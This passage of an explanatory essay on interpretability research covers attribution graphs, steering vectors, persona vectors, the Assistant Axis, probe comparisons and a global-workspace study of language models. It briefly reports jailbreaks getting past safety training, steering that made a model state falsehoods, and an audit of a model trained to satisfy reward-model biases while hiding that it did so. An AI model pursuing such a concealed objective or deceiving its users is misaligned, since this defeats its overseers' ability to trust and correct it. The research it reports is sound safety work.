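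The obvious remedy is to study the fixed weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. But there are millions of features, and many pairs have a strong weight between them even though they are never active together, so the weight has no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues got a readable picture by restricting themselves to features that are active on sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, Haiku works out the approximate size of the answer along one path and the last digit along another. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to features for answers ending in 5. When they suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. (Suppressing the 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 one might expect, so the researchers advise against reading too much into this.)

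The same feature for 6 and 9 also appears in quite different texts. In a list of academic references, it helped Haiku work out that volume 36 of a journal dates from 1995. So some mechanisms do recur across prompts, and for arithmetic researchers can show this.

### Who supplies the concepts?

Anderson's second difficulty was that each level needs new concepts. In an attribution graph, many of these concepts come from the researcher who groups the features. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods covered all the cases they needed.

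Grouping features involves choices. One of the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt responds mainly to Texan law and government, which seems irrelevant to the capital but might matter on another prompt. Another late feature lowers the probability of "Austin" when that is already Haiku's likely answer, and its exact role is unknown. A diagram with only "Texas" and "say Austin" is easier to follow partly because someone chose to leave these details out.

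Labels can also be wrong. For arithmetic, unusually, researchers can plot a feature's activation for every possible sum. When they did, they found many mistakes in labels based on sample texts. For example, they had labeled the "6 plus 9" feature as detecting any sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues expect this problem to be much worse for refusal, where there are dozens of similar features and no complete set of cases to plot.

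The critics are right that the method does not derive "Texas" from millions of weights without help from somebody who already has the concept. But this reliance on people hardly shows that the researchers imposed their concepts on the model, because a badly chosen group would probably fail the interventions. The researchers who found the planned rhyme already had the concept of planning, but they had no reason to apply it at the line break until they saw the graph.

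### Explaining where attention goes

The most serious omission in the original graphs was why an attention head attended to particular positions. The graphs showed only what information the head moved. Ameisen and colleagues admit that this omission made many graphs "essentially useless". For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of features at option B, but not how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year.

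Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. An attention head gives every earlier position a score, based on the activation vector there and the one at the current position. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

attention score = sum over pairs of (activation at current position × activation at earlier position × weight of the pair) + terms for constants and errors

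Suppose a feature for "this calls for a multiple-choice answer" has an activation of 2 at the end of the prompt, and a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3 at "1945". If one attention head's weight for this pair is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to that head's attention score for "1945".

Kamath and colleagues found pairs of roughly this kind in Haiku. When they suppressed the "correct answer" features at option B and activated them at A or C, Haiku's answer changed accordingly. Lieberum and colleagues had found heads in Chinchilla that attend to the right letter, but had not studied how the model determines which letter is right. Kamath and colleagues trace this attention back to the "correct answer" features, though they still only partly understand where those features come from.

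They also explained how Haiku completes a French prompt for the opposite of "petit" (small). Some attention heads attend to an adjective when "opposite" features are active. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku produced French synonyms of "small" instead.

The extension has drawbacks. If 200 features are active at each of two positions, there are 40,000 feature pairs for each head. Kamath and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders at every layer to keep track of which head carries which link, so the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear. A head's attention scores compete with each other, so a full explanation has to cover why the head did not attend to other positions, which the researchers still have to check by hand.

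Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of all attention heads to change one completion. They suspect the Hydra effect, in which backup components compensate for disrupted ones, because fewer than half as many heads were enough when they kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed.

Attention remains a weak point. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers still lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. They propose taking the space in which an attention head compares positions and splitting it into a few interpretable parts. In May 2026, Luger, Kamath and colleagues released an interactive tool for examining single heads across many texts (*HeadVis*).

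### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder learns to predict what the MLPs output, but its training does not require it to compute that output in the same way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms can sort the same list correctly, so a correct result does not show which one a program used.

A cross-layer transcoder can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps that gives the same output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this weakness on a small logical network whose workings were known in advance.

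Suppose a network has four inputs that can each be on or off. Its first layer checks whether inputs 1 and 2 differ and whether inputs 3 and 4 differ, and its second layer checks whether both answers are yes. Four of the 16 possible input combinations give a final "yes". A cross-layer transcoder could have one feature for each of those four combinations at the first layer, and these features could write the final answer directly to the second layer. The transcoder would always give the right answer, but its graph would show a lookup table instead of the network's two steps.

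The penalty on active features encourages this. For weakly active features, the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used is roughly proportional to the length of the vector formed by joining everything a feature writes to all layers. Four features that each write a vector of length 1 into one layer add about 4 units to the penalty. One feature that writes such a vector into each of four layers adds only 2, because the joined vector has length √4. So the penalty is often lower when an early feature writes its consequences into every later layer than when later features compute them.

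Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible example in the Copenhagen prompt. With separate transcoders for each layer, "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers. This reinforcement does not appear in the cross-layer graph. They also found signs that larger transcoders are slightly less faithful to the original model's mechanism, even though they reconstruct its activations better. Better reconstruction therefore does not guarantee a better explanation.

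For the Dallas prompt, the bias towards shallow explanations casts more doubt on the apparent shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin than on the path through Texas. A transcoder that tends to skip intermediate steps is unlikely to have added a false one, and the experiment with California independently supports the Texas step.

### Use by other researchers

The results on addition have the best independent support. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already studied individual neurons in other language models and found a similar collection of rough rules for the size and last digits of a sum. Because the two methods use different units, their agreement makes it less likely that the rules are an artifact of the transcoder.

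*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open library that lets other researchers make their own graphs, including through the website Neuronpedia. Anthropic released it with a set of graphs that nobody had yet analysed, and invited others to look for circuits in them. The library is not an independent replication, since Hanna and Piotrowski built it as Anthropic Fellows with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors.

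Computing time is a moderate obstacle for small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. Every new model needs a new transcoder. The Dallas, rabbit and attention studies and the later one on line breaks all used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, so they provide little evidence about how much of a 2026 frontier model's computation attribution graphs would capture.

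## Does starting from representations avoid the difficulty?

Attribution graphs show how hard it is to get from parts to a whole, even when researchers can inspect every part. Representation engineering, the top-down approach that Zou and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't try to rebuild a model from its components, so a reassembly test doesn't apply to it. But researchers still have to show that it can explain or predict a model's behaviour without that reconstruction.

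### Finding a direction for truthfulness

The basic method has five steps. For truthfulness, they are:

1. Put a set of questions and answers into a prompt that ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
2. Record the activation vector at the last token of each prompt, at a chosen layer.
3. Arrange the examples in pairs, subtract one vector in each pair from the other, and normalise the differences to a common scale.
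4. Find the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. This is the reading vector *v*.
5. Score new text by the dot product of its activation vector *h* with *v*:

score = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + …

Suppose *v* is (0.8, 0.6). An answer with activation vector (2, 1) scores 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, and one with (−1, 0.5) scores −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, so the method picks the first answer as more truthful.

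Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. Step 4 needs no labels because the differences will mostly lie along one line if the examples differ mainly in truthfulness. The researchers need a few labelled examples only to find out which end of the line means "true" and which layer works best.

For something a model does, such as lying, they contrast instructions instead. They tell a chat model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, and collect activation vectors throughout the response. The resulting vector distinguished the two instructions on new examples more than 90% of the time. To change the model's behaviour, they add a multiple of the vector to its activations:

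new activation vector = *h* + *c* × *v*

A positive *c* makes the model more honest, and a negative *c* makes it less honest. With a negative *c*, a model that had correctly named Mount Everest claimed that the world's highest mountain was in the United States.

### What the early scores show

Zou and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. They used LLaMA-2-Chat, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a range for the reading vector because they built it from three different sets of examples:

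| Model size | Standard method | Asking the model to rate answers | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 to 58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 to 54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 to 69.8 |

The standard method picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The stronger alternative prompts the model to rate how truthful each answer is, on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". For the 13-billion-parameter model, the reading vector beats the standard method by 14 to 18 points, but compared with prompting for ratings, it ranges from slightly worse to about 4 points better. Most of the gain over the standard method therefore required no access to the activations. The smallest model provides better evidence for the reading vector, which beat both alternatives there by more than 20 points.

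Steering had a smaller effect. Adding the reading vector raised the 13-billion-parameter model's standard score from 35.9% to 42.4%. A "contrast vector", recalculated for every input by running the input with a truthful and an untruthful instruction, raised the score to 54.0% but used more than three times the computing power.

Zou and colleagues say that reading a concept from activations shows only that the two are correlated. In an experiment on utility (roughly, how pleasant a scenario is), one standard classifier found the direction that predicted utility best, yet steering along it hardly changed the model's output. They also report that a small fraction of runs may score far below average when the examples happen to share a superficial property, which the principal component picks up instead of the concept. Their detectors made similar mistakes. The lie detector responded when a model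 merely discussed the consequences of lying, and the immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text.

### From honesty to personas

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, automate much of this work. A researcher describes a trait such as sycophancy in plain language. The model then answers a set of questions under instructions that encourage the trait and again under instructions that discourage it. A second model scores the answers, and the researcher keeps those that clearly show or avoid the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations:

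persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Developers can then measure new responses along this vector to monitor the trait, or use the vector to find training data that might encourage it. They can also subtract the vector to counter an unwanted change from further training, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin of these directions in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters and published copies from throughout its training. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Vectors from early copies also steered the finished chat model. Traits developed at different rates. The vector for "evil" reached its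 full effect early, while the one for humour had barely begun to work by the end of pretraining. They found broadly the same pattern in a second model.

Persona vectors work better for some traits than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two open models. It counted a trait as a default if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10 points.

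| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | 28 | 18 |
| Neither | 1 | 6 |

A psychologist judged whether 17 traits that a clinician might have were desirable, and approved of every trait that both models showed by default. Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are more useful for finding out how a model's behaviour is organised than for adjusting individual traits. That seems fair, though the contrast between default and steerable traits partly follows from the definitions, because a trait that already scores 95 can gain at most 5 points. One of the two models, gpt-oss-20b, also did the scoring.

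The trait "evil" needed a different method in gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the evil answers used to build the vector. A vector built from a specially trained version of the model worked on the original. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model has no direction for a trait.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models, with 27, 32 and 70 billion parameters, play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost. Rather than starting with one trait, they calculated an average activation vector for each character and looked for the main directions in which these vectors differed.

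The first direction ran from fantastical characters to ones that resemble a helpful AI assistant, and the models' default persona lay close to one end of it. The arrangement of characters along it was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the default persona's average activation minus the average over all the characters.

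In simulated conversations about coding or writing, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis. They drifted away when users disclosed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's next position. In another experiment, a model's position during one reply correlated with how often it gave a harmful answer to the next question, with coefficients of 0.39 to 0.52.

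To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value for the position and raised any activation that fell below it:

new activation vector = *h* + (minimum − position) × *v*, if the position is below the minimum

If the minimum is 5, a position of 2 rises to 5, and a position of 7 stays where it is. In the two models tested, this "activation capping" reduced harmful answers to a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The jailbreaks had originally worked at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter still succeeded. The researchers also chose the best layers and minimum value using these same tests, which may make the result look better than it is.

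### Is this top-down in Anderson's sense?

Representation analysts start from the whole, as Anderson's argument allows, by comparing a model's activations across different behaviors. But they usually stop after one step, once they have found a direction in activation space.

A reading vector for honesty is at the same level as a feature. Both are directions in the same activation space, and if a sparse autoencoder learned a feature for honesty, it could consist of exactly the same numbers as the reading vector. They differ in how researchers find them. Giving a direction a broader label, such as "honesty" rather than "Texas", doesn't make it a new level of organisation.

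The method also does not supply the new concepts that Anderson thought each level needs, because somebody who builds a reading vector already has the concept. Suppose a physicist in 1940 had compared many measurements of a superconductor with the same measurements of an ordinary metal, and found a combination that always distinguished the two. That combination would have been a good detector of superconductivity, but it would not have given anyone the idea of broken symmetry.

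The Assistant Axis comes closer to a discovery, because Lu and colleagues did not specify it in advance. They did choose the characters, with help from another AI model, and a different list might have produced a different main direction. The pretraining result also fits Anderson's picture of stable higher-level variables, because it suggests that a trait's direction persists while training changes the underlying weights.

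The axis still doesn't explain the mechanism. Activation capping is good evidence that the axis affects harmful answers, but it doesn't show which heads move a model along the axis when a user is upset, or why a model far from the assistant end is more willing to help with a crime.

Zou and colleagues describe a "recovery" experiment that would come closer to reassembly. Researchers remove a concept from the model completely, then put back only the activity they identified and see how much of the behaviour returns. Their detailed comparison of methods for utility includes prediction, steering and removal, but not recovery. The main directions that Lu and colleagues found account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. The rest presumably includes the subject and grammar of the response, which a complete account of the model would have to cover too.

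### When steering fails

Average effects can hide a lot of failures. If steering moves 60 answers by 2 points in the intended direction and 40 answers by 1 point in the wrong one, the average is still a respectable gain of 0.8. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured how much a model's preference for the target answer rose with the strength of steering:

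steerability = slope of (logit of target answer − logit of other answer) against steering strength

If the difference between the logits is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0, and 2 at strength 1, steerability is 1.5. A negative value means steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Steerability was negative for almost half the inputs in many of the sets where the effect varied most, and some behaviours could hardly be steered.

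Some of the variation came from irrelevant details. In one set, steering worked better when the target answer was option B, and in another when it was option A, even though the researchers had balanced the options when building the vectors. Most vectors still worked reasonably well on prompts that pushed the model towards or away from the target behaviour, but they worked best when the model already behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt. This is a drawback because steering is often meant to produce behaviour that a model would not otherwise show.

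These results come from two older models, but later studies found that the problem persists and partly explained it. In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) examined 36 sets of questions in one of the models Tan and colleagues used. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

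Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 sets of questions. They calculated how well the examples with and without a behaviour separate:

separation = squared distance between the two groups' averages / total variance within the groups

This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. In artificial data, where the researchers knew the true direction of a concept, it closely tracked how well the steering vector matched that direction. A developer could therefore use it to estimate whether steering is likely to work before trying it. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that they did not show that better separation *causes* better steering, and they did not test free-form writing.

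Side effects are another problem. *VSPO* (2026) cites research showing that steering is sensitive to the choice of layer and strength, and that changing one attribute may change others. When Lu and colleagues steered three models too far from the assistant end, two began to write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering can also have little effect on traits that conflict with safety training. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that stronger steering generally increases a trait's expression steadily, but that traits such as self-interest hardly changed even at high strengths.

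Even successful steering doesn't show that the model uses the steering vector to represent the concept. Suppose the later layers depend only on the first of two entries in an activation vector. Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect on the output as adding (1, 5), so no behavioural test can show which vector the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this for small changes to the activations.

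Their experiments are less convincing than their proof. They used two small models, and mostly compared the effects of different vectors with each other, so two vectors that both did nothing would have looked equivalent. But other studies point the same way. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. The earliest persona vectors in OLMo-3 were about 73 degrees from the final ones, and they steered the finished model too. (Two random directions in such a large space would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the early and late vectors do have something in common.)

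Choosing representations as the unit of analysis does not avoid the difficulty. Sutter and colleagues found a similar problem with causal abstraction, where a successful intervention did not guarantee that the explanation behind it was correct.

### Prediction without a mechanism

Advocates of the top-down approach can reply that this asks too much of it, and point again to psychologists and meteorologists, who make predictions without tracing neurons or molecules. In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott say that developers don't need to understand mechanisms to make progress on safety, because they can define a safety objective, measure directly whether a model's representations meet it, and change the representations if they don't. They compare this to an MRI scan, which shows which areas of the brain are active during a task but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

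This is right about prediction. A parent can use a thermometer to tell that a child is ill without knowing how the body produces a fever. A monitor that reliably warned of deception would be very valuable even if nobody knew how it worked. Anderson's argument gives no reason to think such a monitor is impossible, since using one doesn't require deriving the model's behaviour from its parts.

But people trust thermometers because doctors have compared their readings with the health of many patients. Developers have far fewer confirmed cases of a model deceiving someone without being told to. Zou and colleagues built their honesty vector from a model they had told to lie, then tested it in some scenarios where a model had an incentive to lie but no instruction to. The vector seemed to carry over, but they left a comprehensive evaluation to future research.

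Knowing the mechanism also helps people recognise when a prediction will fail. A child who has taken ibuprofen may have a normal temperature and still be seriously ill. The normal temperature might reassure somebody who knows only that fever accompanies illness, but it will not reassure a doctor who knows how the drug works. A monitor could give the same kind of false reassurance if further training changed how a model represents deception.

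### What a regularity would have to look like

The analogy with psychology and meteorology would be stronger if researchers had general rules relating representations to each other and to behaviour. A good rule would have to hold in models and situations beyond those used to find it. The Assistant Axis partly meets this condition, since it appears in three models from different companies. But the agreement is weaker for less important directions, and the third most important one in Google's Gemma was almost unrelated to its counterparts in the other two models.

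The variables in the rule should also make lower-level details mostly unnecessary, which is what Krakauer and colleagues mean by screening off. A model's position on the Assistant Axis does not do this for harmful behaviour. When Lu and colleagues asked a model to play an angel or a demon, it ended up about equally far from the assistant persona in both roles, but gave more harmful answers as a demon. Someone who knew only the position would have predicted the same rate of harmful answers for both.

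We would also want to know how representations combine. The simplest rule is that adding two vectors produces both traits. Zeng and colleagues tested this with all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, and found that some pairs of steerable traits interfered so badly that both became much weaker. This never happened in pairs that included a default trait. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites one study in which addition worked when the vectors were nearly at right angles, and another which found that directions for the "Big Five" personality traits are not independent. Perhaps addition works reliably when the vectors are nearly at right angles, but someone would have to test this on many more traits and models.

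The closest thing to a law in the original work by Zou and colleagues concerns risk. In decision theory, the risk of an action is its expected loss:

risk = sum over possible outcomes of (probability × loss)

Zou and colleagues found separate directions for probability, utility and risk in one model. Risk here is the expected loss, with gains counted as zero loss, so a 10% chance of losing 5 and a 90% chance of gaining 1 gives a risk of 0.5. For each scenario, they had another model write five likely outcomes, calculated the risk using the probability and utility directions, and compared the result with a direct reading along the risk direction. On a logarithmic scale, the two had a clear linear relationship, particularly in the earlier layers.

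This is the right kind of result because it connects three high-level variables by a rule stated without reference to neurons, but it is far from established. All three directions might respond partly to how alarming a text sounds, which would produce a similar pattern even if the model calculated nothing like an expected loss. To rule this out, researchers could write scenarios that sound alarming but carry little risk and check whether the formula still holds. They could also change the model's representation of probability and check whether its reading for risk changes by the amount the formula predicts.

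## Which approach does better when both are tried on the same task?

Since 2025, several teams have compared the two approaches on practical tasks. They usually use features from a sparse autoencoder to represent bottom-up work. The alternative is either a direction fitted to labelled examples, which is closely related to the reading vector, or an ordinary prompt.

### Detecting harmful requests

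In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on the chat model Gemma 2 9B. The task was to tell from the model's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful. Harmful requests still counted as harmful when they contained a jailbreak that got the model to comply.

The baseline was a linear probe, which scores an activation vector the way a reading vector does, but with weights fitted to labelled examples. The alternative was a sparse probe, which can use only a few autoencoder features. The researchers expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, whereas a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should still apply when the wording changes.

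The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. Both sets included harmless prompts that looked harmful. For example, some training prompts asked the model to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text, and some test prompts asked it to repeat such a text in capitals.

The linear probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the sparse probe did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

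One reason is that the autoencoder discards relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation vector, and measured how much worse it did than a probe on the original vector:

| Autoencoder | Training prompts | Similar new prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

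With the original autoencoder, the loss is about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones, so a test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed the problem.

The result has at least two possible explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect list of features would not give a good sparse probe. Or the autoencoder may have failed to learn the right features. Smith and colleagues suspect that both contribute. The first explanation fits the critics' view that important properties are spread over many components, while the second would be only a fault in one tool.

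The autoencoder's features did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One feature that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, so the autoencoder probably contributed to the linear probe's success.

### Wider tests of detection and steering

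*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on many datasets, because a single task might happen to suit linear probes. It covered four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. In every condition, probes on sparse autoencoder features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe.

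Features did beat the baselines on some datasets. A method that does worse on average can still be useful if it succeeds where others fail, so the researchers also combined several kinds of probe. Combinations that included features did not consistently beat combinations of the baselines alone, which is stronger evidence against the features than the average scores are.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found simpler ways to detect flaws in a dataset, such as reading the ordinary texts that a linear probe scores highest. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were repeatedly misled by promising autoencoder results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

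*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) tested steering as well as detection. A detection method has to recognise a given concept in a text, and a steering method has to bring the concept into a model's answers. A language model created the examples by answering instructions both normally and with the concept included, if possible without copying words from the concept's definition.

Prompting, which needs no access to activations, was the best way to steer, followed by finetuning (further training of the model). Top-down methods based on representations were best at detection. These include the simple difference between averages that researchers also use for persona vectors. Autoencoder features were not competitive at either task.

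Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison understated what autoencoders can do. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, the features steered almost as well as LoRA, a common finetuning method that trains a small number of added weights. This suggests that some of the poor scores came from choosing or labelling features badly, rather than from a lack of useful directions in the dictionary.

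They call their work a partial rebuttal, which seems right. Features that come close to finetuning still rank behind prompting in the original comparison. A supervised procedure also loses some of the appeal of autoencoders, which is that nobody has to decide in advance what to look for.

### What the contests measure

These contests measure how well a tool detects or produces a concept that somebody has already chosen, not whether the whole can be rebuilt from its parts. A correct explanation could easily lose, just as a mechanic who understands an engine may drive more slowly than somebody who doesn't.

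Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, raised a related objection in an online discussion of the DeepMind results. He thought even a perfect decomposition of activations into understandable features might not produce probes that generalise much better. He saw the experiment as testing whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't really a claim about autoencoders.

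He also said that a linear probe is not an interpretability method if people use it only as a classifier and learn nothing from its direction. In that case, its success suggests that the task needs less interpretability of any kind. This is a problem for critics of circuits too, because a probe can do better on the task without explaining anything about the model.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. He also cited failures in several other practical tests, the accumulation of known faults in autoencoders, and the fact that the few successes looked contrived. He would have accepted a close second place, but he thought the large gap meant that the features had missed the right concept.

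Marks thinks interpretability is most useful when no available data can isolate the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies, and in the training data all the nurses are women and all the professors are men. The labels can't show whether the classifier relies on profession or gender. But a person can look through the classifier's features and switch off those that respond to gender. Marks and others did roughly this in earlier work.

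Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, but maintained that features could still help in harder cases. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often, because developers could spend their effort on collecting better data instead of on interpretability.

### Searching for a hidden objective

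Audits are a better test of explanation, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. In 2025, Marks and others trained a model to believe that the reward models scoring its answers during training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and hide that it was doing so. Teams with different levels of access to the model then tried to discover this objective.

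Autoencoders at first seemed to be among the best tools for this audit. Marks later reported that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact words, was also a good baseline. Learning what was in the training data without looking inside the model had been easier than expected. But an auditor can search the training data only if the developer provides it, and real training data may not describe a hidden objective as plainly as this data did.

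So the audit gives some support to using features to look for unknown causes, but much less than it first seemed to. Nanda said most of the interesting uses of autoencoders he knew of involved discovery and generating hypotheses. The rhyming couplets are consistent with this, since Lindsey and colleagues found a plan in the graph they had not expected.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

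After these results, the DeepMind team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool. Later in 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader move away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. Researchers are to measure their progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for those problems and can be tested on today's models.

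Google DeepMind recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. According to Wiblin's introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

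This partly vindicates Hendrycks and Hiscott, who wanted less money and talent to go into mechanistic interpretability. But DeepMind's reasons differ from theirs. The team found particular methods disappointing compared with baselines. It did not conclude that complex systems are hard to explain in terms of their parts. It advises using whichever simple method works, whether or not that method starts from representations.

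In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI (2025) defends the original goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, because knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on. As evidence of progress, he points to circuits that are becoming simpler and passing stricter tests of faithfulness, including circuits in his team's weight-sparse transformers. These transformers are far less capable than commercial models.

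One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories before inventing them. This is a fair argument against judging all research by its results on proxy tasks, but it doesn't help anyone choose between research programmes that have yet to make such a discovery.

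Studying components has also produced some practical returns. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that the discovery of induction heads, one of the groups in the GPT-2 circuit for names, led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Such cases count against the claim that returns have been "roughly nonexistent", although improving an architecture does not necessarily make a model safer.

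### Finding the words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), an Anthropic study, combines ideas from both approaches. It builds on a theory from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run separately, and a small workspace. All the processes can use the information in the workspace, which is why people can talk about it and reason with it. The researchers looked for something similar in language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and took no position on whether models have subjective experiences.

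They began with representations that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activation vector at one layer affects what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. They calculated this effect on 1,000 texts and averaged the results into one matrix per layer:

*J* = average of (change in final activation vector / small change in activation vector at this layer)

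word scores = output matrix × *J* × activation vector

(The full version also normalises the vector before the last step.) The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary and a direction for each token at every layer.

The averaging removes effects that occur only in particular contexts. Suppose a small push along one direction changes the score of "spider" by +2, +3 and +1 in three texts, while a push along another changes it by +3, −2 and −1. The average effect is 2 for the first direction and 0 for the second, so only the first generally makes the model more likely to say "spider".

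About 25 of these directions are usually meaningfully active at any one position. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the activation vectors that can be made by adding together a small number of the directions in non-negative amounts. The J-space part of an actual activation vector never accounts for more than about 10% of the variation.

One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activation vector and swapped them, leaving everything else the same. For example, amounts of 5 and 1 would become 1 and 5. The model then answered 6 instead of 8.

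On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the exchange produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. To check whether the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8", the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. This worked until later layers than the first exchange did, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number of legs.

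### A small part that does most of the work

These exchanges do not show that the J-space is special, because other directions that represent a spider might work just as well. The researchers therefore built representations of concepts from average activations, without using the lens. They split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and exchanged each part separately.

They did this in two experiments. In the first, the model chose an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The table shows how often the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the second, the model answered two-step questions, and the table shows how often its top answer changed to the answer that fit the new concept.

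| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

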